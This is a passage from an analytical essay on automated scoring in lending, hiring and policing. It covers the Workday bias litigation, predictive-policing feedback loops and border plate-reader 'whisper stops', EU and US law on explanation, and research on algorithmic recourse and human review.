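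That is a good argument against tossing coins, but picking a model at random from an accurate set is different. Most of the models would rank a much stronger candidate higher, so that candidate would still have the better chance. If two candidates are almost equal, each should have close to a 50% chance, and always choosing the same one is about as far from fair as possible. Vendors could sensibly start by randomising only near the threshold, where their scores are least useful for predicting who would do the job better. Employers would lose little, and an applicant who fell just short at one company would have a real chance at the next.

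### Mobley v. Workday

Courts have not yet decided who is responsible when many employers use one company's tools. In Mobley v. Workday, Derek Mobley and other applicants allege that Workday's software discriminated against them. In May 2025, the court provisionally let people aged 40 or over join together in a claim of age discrimination. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), the court found that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen applicants.

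The plaintiffs amended their complaint in March 2026 after the judge, Rita Lin, ruled on some of their claims. HR Dive reports that they now allege the tools used information such as employment gaps and medical leave, which could disadvantage disabled people. They also argue that California law applies because Workday controls the tools from its headquarters there. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that a judge called Workday's opposing view "odd" because it would seem to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and other countries.

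Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that in June 2026 the court refused to dismiss claims against Workday. The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't establish that the software discriminated against anyone.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings Workday made in response on 10 November. One opposes letting the plaintiffs sue on behalf of nationwide classes of applicants, which Workday says could include millions of people. The other asks the judge to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of them.

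Workday's main argument is, in effect, that its customers don't all screen applicants the same way. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, but each decides whether to switch on the disputed features and how to set them up. The company says two firms built those features using different data, and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject. It also says applicants described the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

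If those figures are right, fewer than one in five of these employers had a disputed feature switched on, so using the same vendor didn't usually mean screening applicants the same way. The comparison is weaker evidence that the features made no difference. Most applications fail under any system, so applicants could report rejection from both sets of employers even if the software had made rejection much more likely at one set. Measuring the features' effect would require rejection rates for similar applicants with and without them, and Bot Mutiny notes that the filings don't give the number of people the software rejected.

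The plaintiffs also have to prove more than systemic rejection, because no general rule of US law forbids many employers from rejecting the same person for the same bad reason. Their claims concern discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins them, applicants may have to sue separately, and each would start with a record of their own rejections and little evidence of how other applicants fared.

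## What does the evidence from policing show?

Lenders and employers score people who apply to them, but police software can score anyone who lives on a particular street, has an arrest record or drives past a camera. Few of those people find out. Some systems score places to help police decide where to patrol. Others score individuals to predict who will commit a crime or become the victim of one. A newer kind, now spreading in the United States, flags patterns of movement, such as a quick drive to the Mexican border and back.

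Most of the careful studies concern systems that police have since abandoned. Chicago dropped its list of high-risk people in 2019, and Los Angeles stopped using PredPol, the best-known program for scoring places, in 2020. There is much less research on the systems that flag drivers.

### Scoring places

PredPol treated crimes like earthquakes, which set off aftershocks nearby. If someone burgled a house on Dana's street last week, the program expected another burglary there soon. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the rate of crime in an area at time *t*:

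rate(*t*) = *μ* + the sum, over past crimes *i*, of *θω*e^(−*ω*(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here *μ* is the area's background rate, *tᵢ* is the time of each past crime, *θ* is the average number of further crimes each one triggers, and *ω* determines how quickly that effect fades. The formula contains nothing about who lives in the area.

PredPol's developers helped run a randomised trial with the Los Angeles police. On some days officers patrolled areas the algorithm had chosen, and on others they patrolled areas a crime analyst had chosen using intelligence reports and maps of recent crime. The algorithm's areas contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analyst's. Patrols based on the algorithm's forecasts reduced crime by 7.4% on average, while patrols based on the analyst's had no significant effect.

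That is good evidence that software can beat an analyst, though some of the researchers had a commercial interest in the result. But a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistically significant reduction in property crime (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment*).

Jeffrey Brantingham, one of PredPol's developers, later led a study of arrests during the Los Angeles trial. Each racial or ethnic group made up about the same share of arrests whether officers were following the algorithm or the analyst. This suggests that the algorithm didn't make arrests more unequal, though they may already have been unequal.

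### A feedback loop in two districts

PredPol learned from recorded crimes, and police record more crime where they patrol more. Ensign and colleagues used a simple model to work out what happens when software learns from crimes recorded on patrols it directed.

Suppose one officer covers two districts, East and West. Crime is equally common in both, and the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to either. But the old records list 200 crimes in East and 100 in West, only because police used to patrol East more. Each morning, software picks a district at random, with chances in proportion to the recorded crimes. Over the next 300 days, the officer spends about 200 days in East, finding about 20 crimes, and about 100 in West, finding about 10. The records now show about 220 crimes in East and 110 in West. East still has twice as many recorded crimes, so the software keeps sending the officer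 there twice as often, and the new records never correct the imbalance.

Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to East and 11% of visits to West, and each district starts with 100 recorded crimes. If patrols were proportional to crime, West would get about 52% of the officer's time. Ensign and colleagues prove that the software will eventually send the officer to West every day, though with rates this close, that would take a very long time. When East's record has grown to 1,000 crimes, West's will have reached about 1,260, which gives West 56% of the patrols.

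The effect was much stronger in a simulation that used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, and gradually dropped old records. The busier of two areas should have received 57% of the patrols but ended up with all of them.

Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can call the police from a district that has no patrols, but they didn't remove it in the simulations. The loop should therefore matter most for offences that police usually discover themselves, such as drug possession, and less for offences that residents usually report, such as burglary.

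Ensign and colleagues also propose a remedy in which the software ignores some discoveries from the places police visit most. In the first example, the officer spends two-thirds of the time in East, so the software would discard two-thirds of the 20 crimes found there and one-third of the 10 found in West. That leaves about seven from each, which correctly suggests that the districts are alike. The remedy worked in simulations of PredPol, but the simulations assumed that officers and residents record crime at its true rate. If people in one district distrust the police and rarely call them, the software could still misjudge how the districts compare.

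The loop means that Dana's street could stay under heavy patrol because of decisions police made before she moved there, even if no burglar comes back.

### Scoring people

Chicago police used the Strategic Subject List to try to predict gun violence. In a 2013 pilot, the department identified 426 people at the highest risk of involvement and gave their names to local commanders, who were supposed to intervene before anyone was shot. A person could score highly because police had once arrested them alongside somebody who was later killed.

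Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the pilot for the RAND Corporation. They compared people on the list with others who had been about as likely to be listed, and checked whether homicides across the city fell below the existing trend. People on the list were no more or less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, and the evaluation found no effect on homicides across the city. But police were more likely to arrest people on the list for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases.

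The study shows that knowing who was at risk didn't help police protect them, perhaps because the commanders had little guidance on what to do with the names. The predictions may still have been accurate.

In 2011, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, began an "intelligence-led policing" program that kept a list of "prolific offenders" and flagged schoolchildren as at risk. According to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff’s Office Agrees To End ‘Predictive Policing’ Program*, a child could be flagged for getting one D in a semester, missing three or four days in a quarter or being the victim of a personal crime.

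Deputies repeatedly visited people on the list and their families, and wrote tickets for tall grass or missing house numbers if they didn't cooperate. One former deputy said the orders were to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue", according to the Institute for Justice (2021), the law firm that represented four residents. Other evidence supports this account. Another deputy wrote in an email that the goal was to get people to "move away or go to prison", and a third boasted in a performance review of issuing a mother so many citations that she was evicted, according to the Institute for Justice (2025). Body camera footage also showed deputies using minor code violations to retaliate.

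Robert Jones, one of the residents who sued, told FOX 13 News that deputies came to his home hundreds of times in a year and arrested his teenage son 16 times. They arrested Jones six times, once over grass and once over the numbers on a house he was renting.

In 2022, the sheriff's office said that the program had reduced crime and that it wouldn't apologise (Reason, *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit*, 2024). The office settled in December 2024, just before the trial. According to Wilson's *Case Closed* (2024), the sheriff admitted repeated constitutional violations and promised never to resume the program. A sheriffs' insurance fund paid the $105,000 settlement.

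Better software would not have fixed this, because deputies would have had no right to drive a child's mother out of her home even if every child on the list had been certain to commit a crime.

### Flagging drivers

In *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, Tau and Burke (2025) describe a US Border Patrol program that monitors millions of drivers. Their Associated Press investigation drew on interviews with eight former officials and on thousands of pages of documents.

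Cameras, some hidden in traffic barrels, photograph licence plates and record where each car passed. An algorithm flags unusual movements for an agent to inspect. The agent may tip off local police, who find a traffic offence that gives them a legal reason to stop the car. Officers call this a "whisper stop". Reasons for suspicion have included using back roads, driving a rental car and making a short trip to the border region. Tau and Burke couldn't establish exactly how the algorithm defines an unusual route.

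In March 2022, Alek Schott drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, for a business meeting and stayed overnight. On his way home, a Bexar County deputy stopped him at the Border Patrol's request, supposedly for drifting out of his lane. Schott refused to allow a search of his truck, but deputies searched it after a police dog appeared to signal that it had smelled drugs. They found nothing. Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026) describes video in which the dog's handler seems to prompt the signal, and Schott's dashcam showed that he had stayed in his lane.

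A federal jury found the county liable in September 2026, but on narrower grounds than some headlines suggested. *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026) reports that the verdict rested on evidence that the traffic violation never happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. A deputy who waits until a flagged driver actually speeds might therefore face less legal risk. The following month, a federal judge ruled that police had violated another driver's rights by searching licence plate records without a warrant. Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) quotes the judge as calling the camera system "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance".

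Texas police stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo in February 2025, also at the Border Patrol's request, while he was driving packages from South Carolina to the Mexican border for a small trucking company. They found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in customers' cash. Prosecutors brought no charges. His employer estimates that clearing him and recovering the trailer cost $20,000 in legal fees.

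The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues that such stops are becoming more common. In *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns*, Stanley (2026) lists cases from several states and describes how Grace Knowles was stopped on a road trip in September 2025. Knowles says the officer told her that he worked for the FBI and that a scan of her plate had revealed "suspicious travel patterns", then showed her a map of everywhere cameras had seen her car. Her case is much less well documented than Schott's, since her account is the only source and it isn't clear whose software the officer was using.

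Whisper stops are also dishonest. The lender that rejected Dana told the truth, but these officers hide the reason for the stop, and a driver who thinks it is about a lane change may agree to a search they would otherwise refuse. Telling drivers the real reason would remove that objection, but they would still be detained.

The Border Patrol's parent agency says it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework", but it won't give details, citing national security. Flock Safety, a company that sells plate readers to police, advertises software that alerts them to suspect vehicles seen in several states. Flock says the software is meant to uncover trafficking and organised theft. In 2025 it told the Associated Press that it had paused its pilot programs with federal agencies "for now".

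### How often are the flags right?

A former Border Patrol agent told Tau and Burke that the program found contraband 85% of the time once he learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another sector knew of no successful seizures based on travel patterns alone. Each claim is one person's account. The deputy who stopped Schott told him that "nine times out of ten, this is what happens", which Schott's lawyers took to mean that most searches find nothing.

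The arithmetic makes the lower figure easier to believe. Suppose a million cars pass the cameras and 100 of them carry contraband. The algorithm flags 80 of those 100 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest. Even this low error rate produces about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly 93% of flagged drivers have done nothing wrong. For 85% of its flags to be correct while still catching those 80 smugglers, the algorithm could wrongly flag only about 14 drivers in the million.

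The agent could still have been telling the truth if he acted only on the strongest patterns or combined the flags with other intelligence. But the agency could settle the question by publishing the number of stops and the number that found something. The number of people affected by the program is unknown.

### The case for prediction

Police have always had to decide where to go and whom to stop, so the fair comparison for software is what they would do without it. One former Border Patrol official described the license plate program as a more sophisticated version of the hunches agents used to develop from experience.

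Police officers' hunches about who is carrying a weapon can be very poor. In *Precinct or Prejudice?* (2016), Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff examined stops in New York in which officers suspected someone of carrying an illegal weapon. In more than 40% of these stops, the chance of finding one was below 1%. If police had made only the 6% of stops with the highest chance of finding a weapon, they would still have found most of the weapons, and the people they stopped would have been less disproportionately Black and Hispanic. By using a score to choose stops this way, police would have avoided interfering with most of the people they stopped.

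But that model ranked stops using what officers had seen or heard at the time, such as a suspicious bulge. The plate program looks for suspects among people no officer has noticed. The model can reduce the number of stops, while the plate program is likely to create new ones. In *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (2026), Jake Laperruque calls the result "synthetic suspicion" and argues that it replaces evidence and human judgement. He cites reports that the Department of Homeland Security also flags people because of their financial activity.

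The evidence is better for sending patrols to places. Crime is concentrated in a few locations, and the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) describes place-based prediction as an extension of "hot spots" policing, which has some of the strongest evidence in criminology. Crime also limits people's options. If patrols prevent burglaries on Dana's street, she may feel able to take a night shift and leave her flat empty. An assessment of policing based on people's capabilities has to count this benefit as well as the police stops.

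Plate readers have ordinary uses too. Flock says its technology supported more than a million investigations and incidents in 2025 (Greenwood, 2026, *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*). In a survey, over 40% of its customers said it had played a part in at least half of their stolen-car recoveries. These are the company's own figures. Police can also find a car reported stolen without using an algorithm to assess everyone else's journeys.

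### What the European Union bans

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means using software to evaluate personal data about someone, such as their finances, behaviour or movements. The Act's preamble says people should be judged on what they have done, and gives nationality, debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that aren't enough on their own.

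Many uses remain lawful because of the word "solely". Police may use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. They may also use risk scores that combine profiling with other relevant facts. The Act treats these scores as high-risk and subjects them to other duties. Scoring places is generally allowed because it doesn't assess a particular person, so police in Europe could still send a patrol to Dana's street.

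Pasco's flagging of schoolchildren for bad grades and absences is close to what the ban was written to prevent, assuming the software was advanced enough to count as AI. Chicago's list is harder to classify because it used arrest records, which are at least connected to crime. Flagging drivers is also harder to classify. It profiles them by their travel patterns, and an agent who only glances at a flag adds no facts about a crime. But the preamble says the ban doesn't cover customs authorities that use known trafficking routes to predict where drugs are, and a border agency would probably rely on that exception.

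### People who are scored and never stopped

Philosophers who disagree about whether the lender interfered with Dana can agree that a police stop is an interference, even if some think a justified stop leaves the person as free as before. They disagree more about the millions of drivers who are recorded by cameras but never stopped.

Berlin and Hayek would mostly say that nobody has interfered with these drivers. Carter and Kramer would look at the risk of being stopped. Suppose a salesman makes Schott's trip once a month, and each trip has a one-in-200 chance of leading to a stop. Over five years, he has about a 26% chance of at least one. On this view, he is somewhat less free to do his job and travel undisturbed, even if he is never stopped. A driver who never goes near the border has lost almost nothing.

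Pettit would be concerned about both drivers if agents can have them stopped at will. The Border Patrol writes its own criteria for suspicion, and former officials told Tau and Burke that it has offered to drop charges to avoid revealing details of its cameras. Drivers can hardly contest a flag they never hear about. The courts provide some control, as Schott's case shows, but he needed four and a half years and a law firm that didn't charge him. A Florida appeal court found that Pasco's sheriff had unlawfully withheld records of the program, according to Southern Legal Counsel, which brought that case.

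Under the capability standard, it matters whether people who are scored change what they do. If they no longer visit relatives near the border or they avoid friends with arrest records, they have lost something even if police never stop them. OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reports that Senator Edward Markey said the Border Patrol's surveillance "chills lawful expression and assembly". That is plausible, but he was making an accusation rather than reporting a measurement.

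The closest evidence comes from people who have had contact with the police. The sociologist Sarah Brayne found in 2014 that Americans who had been stopped, arrested, convicted or imprisoned were less likely than similar people to deal with hospitals, banks, formal employers and schools, all of which keep records. They were no less likely to take part in religious or civic groups, which suggests that they were avoiding records rather than other people. But they had all at least been stopped, so the study can't show what a score does by itself.

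Secrecy makes a direct test difficult, because people can't respond to a score they don't know about. Now that the cameras have been publicized, researchers may be able to compare traffic on monitored and unmonitored roads before and after local news reports about them. Drivers who changed their routes might still attract attention, because the Border Patrol's system looks for drivers who seem to be avoiding its checkpoints and treats them as suspicious.

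## Can reasons, appeals and a second chance restore autonomy?

Drivers can't plan around a flag they have never heard of. People who apply for loans and jobs often have a milder version of this problem, because they know that software will score them but not what would raise the score. The philosopher Bram Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that this lack of knowledge undermines their autonomy even if the software is accurate and fair.

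Vaassen imagines a government that fills all its jobs using a system called GOV-1. No committee or rival program would choose better candidates, and anyone unhappy with a result can ask for a second opinion. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers on its questionnaire. A student who hopes to work for the government can't tell whether to spend a year abroad, take an extra maths course or keep her role in the student union. She also can't judge how much time with friends and family is worth giving up for this ambition.

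On Vaassen's account, a system is opaque to people to the extent that they can't grasp what causes its results. They need to know which changes to an application would change the outcome, but they don't need to see the code. An applicant can learn this from "Your references were unconvincing" but not from a list of the artificial neurons that fired. A human committee can be just as opaque, and Vaassen thinks it then threatens autonomy in the same way. The argument also implies that reasons are most useful before anyone applies, since a refusal letter would reach the student after she had chosen her courses.

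### What could people reasonably endorse?

There may be systems that people shouldn't have to accept even if everyone understands them. *Some Cases, Some Ground Clearing* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) discusses the sentencing of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin. In 2013, police caught Loomis after he fled a stolen car from which another man had fired a shotgun at a house. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The judge ordered a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending from facts such as prior arrests, employment and criminal associates. Loomis scored high on all three risk scales. The report warned against using the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be, but the prosecution urged the judge to use them, and the judge referred to them at sentencing.

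The three philosophers think the court wronged Loomis even if he would have received the same sentence without the scores. In their view, it is permissible to subject people to such a system only under principles they could all reasonably endorse, because the principles fit their own values or are fair terms of cooperation. Whether people could endorse them depends on how reliable the system is, whether it judges people on things they are responsible for, how much is at stake, and whether it burdens some groups more than others.

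COMPAS does badly on this test. Researchers associated with its developer found it accurate in about 68% of cases, which is a weak basis for a prison sentence. Its questionnaire asks whether a defendant's parents separated and whether a parent was ever in jail. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. Loomis is white, so he couldn't make that complaint, but the test requires that everyone subject to the system could endorse the system. The philosophers find it easier to accept the same scores for deciding who gets drug treatment or help with housing, because a mistake would do less damage. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence in 2016, but said that a risk score must not be the deciding factor.

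The test is harder to apply to Dana's loan. She could probably endorse a rule that counts her missed payments, but not one that marks her down because her last employer went bankrupt. In between, much depends on what people can reasonably be held responsible for, and the philosophers say this varies too much between fields for a general answer.

Being responsible for something is also different from being able to change it. Dana may be responsible for an old default that she can't undo. She could change her postcode by moving house, though it would be unfair to hold her address against her.

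### When no action helps

Recourse is a rejected person's ability to obtain a different decision through actions open to them. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) was the first paper to study it explicitly in automated decisions. To find out whether a model gives someone recourse, researchers first work out how each feature it uses could change. Some features, such as place of birth, can't change. Some can change in only one direction, since people can gain a degree but not lose one. Others change together, since a person who adds two years to their credit history also gets two years older.

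These rules define the action set, *A*(*x*), which contains every change the person could make. Applying each change to their current features gives the reachable set, or all the profiles they could have:

*R*(*x*) = { *x* + *a* : *a* in *A*(*x*) }

The person has recourse if at least one profile in *R*(*x*) scores above the lender's threshold. If none does, the model has given them a "fixed prediction".

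Suppose Dana scores 0.42 and the threshold is 0.50. She could pay off a credit card, open a savings account, or do both. She can't change any of the model's other inputs this year, including her age and the old default.

| What Dana does | Her score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.42 |
| Opens a savings account | 0.44 |
| Pays off the card | 0.46 |
| Does both | 0.48 |

Her best reachable score is 0.48, so nothing she can do now would get her approved. The lender could send her a completely accurate list of reasons, and she could still be refused after acting on every reason within her control. She might have recourse over a longer period, since old defaults eventually drop off credit reports, but she needs the car now.

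A more accurate model doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with only two features: whether loan applicants have applied before and whether they are at least 60. The most accurate model refuses only the 42 people who meet both conditions. They can't get younger or undo an earlier application, so the model will always refuse them, including the 15 who would have repaid.

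Kothari and colleagues then trained three types of model on each of three public credit datasets. Depending on the model and the data, between 0.2% and 31.3% of refused applicants had no recourse. The highest figure came from a random forest trained on home-equity loan data. XGBoost, another method that combines decision trees, was about as accurate on the same data but left only 22.3% without recourse. A lender could therefore reduce the problem with little loss of accuracy by checking for it when choosing a model.

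These figures are too low in one respect, because the researchers ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone, and many people would lack the time or money for other changes. But the models were not ones that real lenders use, and the results vary widely. When Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, trained their own XGBoost model on the home-equity data, 53.1% of refused applicants had no recourse. The studies can't show how common the problem is among real borrowers, but they show that a developer can easily cause it by accident.

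Software that generates advice for rejected applicants may not reveal the problem either. Kothari and colleagues tested one such program, DiCE, on the people their XGBoost model had rejected, and it suggested impossible changes to 42.1% of them.

Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, developed a way to find whole groups of people whose prediction cannot change. They tested it on a tool that Pennsylvania designed to help judges with sentencing. The tool adds up points for 37 features and rates offenders as low-risk if they score under five. They held age and gender fixed and let everything else vary, including criminal history. Two groups, one of them men aged 21 to 25, could never be rated low-risk. Ustun and colleagues had warned about this in 2018, arguing that a defendant with a clean record should always be able to get a favourable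 prediction, since otherwise some people would be condemned for their age alone.

The method needs only the scoring rules and a description of the people they apply to, so a regulator could use it before a system made any decisions about real people. It works only on fairly simple models, in which each feature adds or subtracts points.

### Why a second chance matters

The philosophical case for recourse begins with the fact that a person's plans depend on one another. *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) describes someone in much the same position as Dana, who needs a loan to buy a car, a car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. Being refused the loan upsets the whole plan. The paper cites a New Jersey study of people with suspended driving licences, in which 42% said they had lost their jobs, and 45% of those who lost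 a job couldn't find another.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano borrow Pettit's idea that some goods are valuable because they hold up when circumstances change. A friend is someone who would help you in many situations, including ones that never arise. Likewise, people have recourse if they could get a bad decision reversed in a wide range of circumstances, and know that they could. Someone who gets a loan because a lender picks its model at random is lucky but doesn't have recourse. Without recourse, people have little reason to make long-term plans, because any refusal could end those plans. They add a Kantian argument that human dignity rests on our ability to set goals and direct our own lives, and that we can't do either under rules we don't understand well enough to plan around.

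In *From Explanation to Recommendation*, Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022) base recourse on the capability approach instead. They think a system should recommend things a person could do, not just explain its decision. A lender that told Dana about several routes to a loan would give her more real opportunities than one that told her about only the easiest.

Neither argument requires lenders to approve people who won't repay. A lender could offer Dana a small loan first and count her payments towards a larger one. That would give her a way to raise her score above 0.48 and give the lender better evidence about her.

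### Can advice do harm?

Telling people how to change a score may encourage them to change only the score. In an example from *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), an insurer's model gives better scores to people who drive minivans. A driver who buys one gets a better score without becoming any safer. If many people do this, minivans will no longer predict safe driving. The insurer may then remove the benefit from its next model, and the driver will lose the better score they bought the minivan to get.

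The paper proposes recommending only actions that reduce the real risk as well as the predicted one, such as learning to drive more safely. People who want to challenge the model rather than meet its criteria should be able to see all of it. Limiting recommendations this way seems right for most applicants but unfair to some. A careful driver with a small hatchback may have nothing to improve, so buying a minivan could be the only way to get the price they deserve for how they drive. The insurer caused this problem by using car type as a stand-in for how well someone drives.

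The same advice can also be much harder for one person to follow than for another. Suppose two borrowers would each get a loan if they paid off a $1,500 card balance. One has $8,000 in savings and can pay it off now. The other can spare $50 a month, so it will take two and a half years, even if the card charges no interest. Programs that look for the smallest change needed usually treat these two cases as identical. Vaassen similarly points out that some people could find a better-paid job more easily than they could move to another postcode, while for others moving would be easier. He suggests offering a range of realistic strategies, though he isn't sure how practical that would be.

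A deeper objection is that people who follow such advice are still pursuing somebody else's target. Ji complains that research on recourse begins only after the system has defined success, and doesn't consider how people come to want that outcome or whether they can question it. If GOV-1 published its weights, the student could plan her career, but she might give up the student union for a year abroad that she didn't want. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (2021), another chapter by Rubel and colleagues, describes a woman, Bari, whose community expects her to cook, care for relatives and obey her husband. She has plenty of freedom in how she meets these expectations, but little control over her life as a whole. A borrower with five ways to satisfy one lender's formula has similar freedom.

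How serious this is depends on what the formula rewards and how many institutions use it. It is reasonable to ask borrowers to pay their debts on time, and most people would want to do so anyway. It would be much more troubling if every employer rewarded the same hobbies, because teenagers might then choose hobbies to suit the software. Explaining the formula more clearly could make that worse, so somebody also needs the power to change what it rewards.

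### The right to reasons in the United States

A rejected person may also think the decision was wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, which aims to change a future decision, from contestability, which aims to change a past one. Legal rights to be given reasons are supposed to help with both.

Since 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) explains that these must be factors the lender actually scored, and that the lender may not leave out any principal reason. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed that this duty applies to complex algorithms too. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the duty remains,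 and the 2026 rule that removed the effects test didn't change it. The Act covers only credit, so it gives Dana no right to reasons from the five employers.

Lenders don't have to say how a factor counted against someone or what would have changed the result. According to Cheon and colleagues, they typically use software to estimate how much each feature contributed to the score, then list the top few. The researchers tested this on refused applicants in the home-equity data, using a logit model and a popular method called SHAP to list four features for each person. Of these applicants, 41% could have been approved by changing one feature, while the rest had no recourse or needed to change several at once. Only 22.7% of all the refused applicants received a list that included a feature they could have changed alone to get approved.

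Even a useful reason can mislead people if it's given without the amount of change needed. In another dataset, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant who was using 99% of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. Another applicant could have got a loan only by earning less.

Shanklin and colleagues show how a notice can omit the factor most worth fixing. They examine a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing reasons. Suppose a short credit history and a high card balance add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The method assigns 2 of the 4 shared points to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the applications. Yet reducing the card balance would remove all 4 points. If the high balance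 were a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Judging each factor by what would happen if it alone changed can also go wrong. If a borrower has two problems and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one makes no difference, so neither would qualify as a cause. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender must justify its method by the notice's purpose. The most useful notice for a rejected borrower would probably list steps to take as well as causes.

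### Explanation and review in the European Union

European law gives some people the right to challenge an automated decision as well as to learn the reasons for it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect someone. If the article allows such a decision because it is necessary for a contract or because the person consented, that person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

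Vaassen worried in 2022 that companies could avoid these rules by adding a token human reviewer. The EU Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so Article 22 then applies to the agency even though another company refuses the loan. But the article may still not apply if a loan officer gives real weight to other evidence.

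A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used her data to reach the result, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough (C-203/22). It suggested that a company might meet this duty by telling customers how far the result would have changed with different data. A company that claims its method is a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer can see.

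This comes close to what Vaassen wanted, but such an explanation doesn't always offer recourse. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* gives the example of telling a job applicant that she would have got an interview if she had been three years younger. She can't change her age, though she might be able to use the explanation in a discrimination claim.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and recruitment, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, it applies even if a person made the final decision, but it doesn't include a right to have anyone reconsider that decision.

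Most of the Act's protections for people like Dana are not yet in force. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as lending and hiring to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The postponed duties include managing risks, keeping records and providing human oversight. Article 86 is not among them, but it depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, so it is unclear how much applicants can rely on it before December 2027.

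### Does human review change the outcome?

A right to human review achieves little if the reviewer just repeats the score. Ji summarises research showing that people who work with algorithmic recommendations can become complacent and rely on them too much, even when they have formal authority to disagree. The scores can also change how much weight people give other evidence.

But reviewers don't always defer to the software. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made a program display some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Unlike reviewers who see only a score, they could consult the caller's account and the family's records.

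Disputes over data can change outcomes too, though usually not by much. In a 2012 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, about one in five consumers got a credit bureau to correct an error in at least one of their reports. Only about one in 20 saw a credit score change by more than 25 points.

These studies concern mistakes, but Dana's score may not contain any. If a reviewer checks the calculation and gets 0.42 again, her appeal will fail. To help her, the reviewer would need to consider evidence that the model doesn't use, such as a job offer that depends on having a car, and have the authority to approve her despite the score. But a reviewer who can approve anyone is a doorkeeper of the kind Pettit worries about, so the reviewer's decisions would need the same outside checks as Birch's.

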